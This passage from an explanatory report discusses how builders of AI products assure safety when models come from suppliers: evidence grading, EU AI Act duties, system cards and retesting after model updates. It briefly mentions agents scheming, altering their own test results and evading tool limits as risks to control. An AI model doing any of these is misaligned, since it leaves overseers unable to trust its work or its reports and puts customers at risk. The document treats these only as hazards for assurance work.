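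Under this rule, better test results from Google DeepMind could not make up for missing evidence about RobotCorp's own oversight. But a safeguard can change which evidence a safety claim needs. If a force limiter protects people whatever the robot's model perceives, the claim needs evidence about the limiter instead of the model's vision. If the limiter relies on the same camera as the model, evidence about the model's vision is still needed, because one trick could make both fail.

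Singh and colleagues say that the grades are only a ranking and do not give a probability of safety. Strong grades throughout do not prove that the evidence is sufficient when taken together. An office assistant whose web reader, file tool and email tool each had Strong evidence could still leak files if nobody had thought to ask about the combination. Choosing the evidence a claim needs also takes judgement. A builder can therefore use the rule to find that its case is too weak, but can't use it to approve a system in the way that the five comparisons are used to approve a loop.

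### What the law requires and system cards provide

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this information compulsory. Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 has required providers of new general-purpose models to give builders documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must let builders understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, the types of system it can go into, its acceptable-use policy, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, the technical means needed to integrate it, and information about its training data.

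This is closer to a data sheet than to a safety manual. The minimum list does not include failure modes, test results or safeguards that the builder has to provide. Article 53 also lets providers protect trade secrets and exempts many open-source models from this duty.

Article 25 goes further for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The system's provider must have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or other component, specifying the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. In principle, a builder could use such an agreement to obtain everything on Barrett and colleagues' list, but a small company may lack the bargaining power to get it from a large developer.

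Under the same article, a company that makes an ordinary AI system high-risk by changing its purpose legally becomes the system's provider. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including these duties, to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. It did not postpone Article 53 for new models.

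For now, a builder's main source is usually the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model. System cards typically describe tests for dangerous capabilities, harmful answers, resistance to planted instructions and deceptive behaviour, so they are a reasonable start on the capability results that Barrett and colleagues want. But the results come from the developer's own test setup, and in tests by Zhou and colleagues, an agent's safety depended on the combination of model and harness. Unlike a list of application conditions, a card seldom states which safeguards must be in place for a result to hold.

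### After the model changes

Unlike a plant, which chooses when to fit a redesigned barrier, a builder may have no say in when its model changes. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier can update a model without notice, so a builder cannot assume that the system it assessed is still the one it is running.

RobotCorp's team dealt with this by tying its safety claim to a specific combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of the three changes, such as in a move from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6, the agent may propose changes to the product but not add code to it until RobotCorp has repeated the tests. This protects the company only if the supplier announces updates and lets customers stay on the old version during retesting, so the supply agreement should include both promises.

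Suspending an agent does not remove its code from robots already in customers' factories. If RobotCorp found that an agent had been scheming, it would have to trace that agent's contributions, check every product that contained them, and recall any that failed.

Repeating the whole assessment after every update would be slow. Zheng and colleagues argue that a builder should have to redo only the contracts and evidence that the change affects. If a new vision model meets the same contract as the old one, the rest of a vehicle's safety argument can stay unchanged. If the update changes what the outputs mean, for instance by reporting doubtful objects as certain, several later claims may fail together. They present this as a goal for research, because nobody yet has a reliable way to trace which evidence a change affects.

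Limits that a tool enforces, such as a spending cap, still apply when the model changes, though the builder should check that a more capable model cannot get around them. But the builder needs to retest claims about the model's behaviour, such as how often it gives wrong advice, in their own system.

Those tests are still needed when a newer model scores higher, since it may improve on one task but not on another, as Shen and colleagues found with teams of agents. One of the templates from Lee and colleagues supports the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". It requires a controlled update process, a comparison with the previous version, and live measurements that stay within preset limits. The comparison covers only behaviour measured in both versions.

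When a model changes, the supplier can repeat its tests once for all its customers and report what changed, but only the builder can test the new model with its own tools, data and staff. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system also has to repeat the formal conformity assessment if the change counts as a substantial modification. The 61508 Association similarly advises buyers of ordinary components to check that the certificate covers the software version on sale and, if the certificate is several years old, to ask whether anyone has inspected the manufacturer since.

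### Can a supplier foresee every use?

Developers might reply that nobody can write a safety manual for a product that could be used in a hospital, a bank or a robot factory. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, partly agrees, arguing that evaluating a general-purpose model for every conceivable task is intractable and that safety engineers would never try. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not "generic" vehicles.

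Khlaaf borrows her answer from self-driving cars, whose makers define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. For an AI system, she proposes that the description cover the application, the people involved, the routes by which data enters and leaves, the groups the system could harm and the assets at risk. Each intended use then gets its own risk assessment, even if the model is the same.

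Like AI suppliers, makers of barriers and car chips do not foresee every use, and they leave the customer to check their limits or assumptions. But a barrier's limits only have to prevent ignition, while an AI supplier's assumption about how people will use a model covers only the uses the supplier imagined.

Suppliers can also set conditions of use to avoid responsibility. A supplier could require an expert to check every output, which would protect the supplier but make the model useless for most purposes. A builder can hold a supplier to its conditions only if they are specific enough to check and realistic enough to meet. "The agent must not be able to alter its own test results" is such a condition, but "use responsibly" is too vague to check or meet.

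Khlaaf's paper also raises a difficulty for Barrett and colleagues' recommendations. Engineers can give failure rates for hardware because parts wear out or break at random, at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, so the same input can cause the same failure every time. A trained model's design determines how it learns, but not what it learns. A supplier's failure rate for a model would therefore mean much less than one for a relay. A record of known failures and their circumstances would still help a builder decide what to guard against, although a failure's absence from the record would be weak evidence that it can't happen.

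Google DeepMind could have supplied much of the information RobotCorp lacked without knowing about robots. For example, it could have put a figure on "severe" harm and listed the oversight on which its claim relied.
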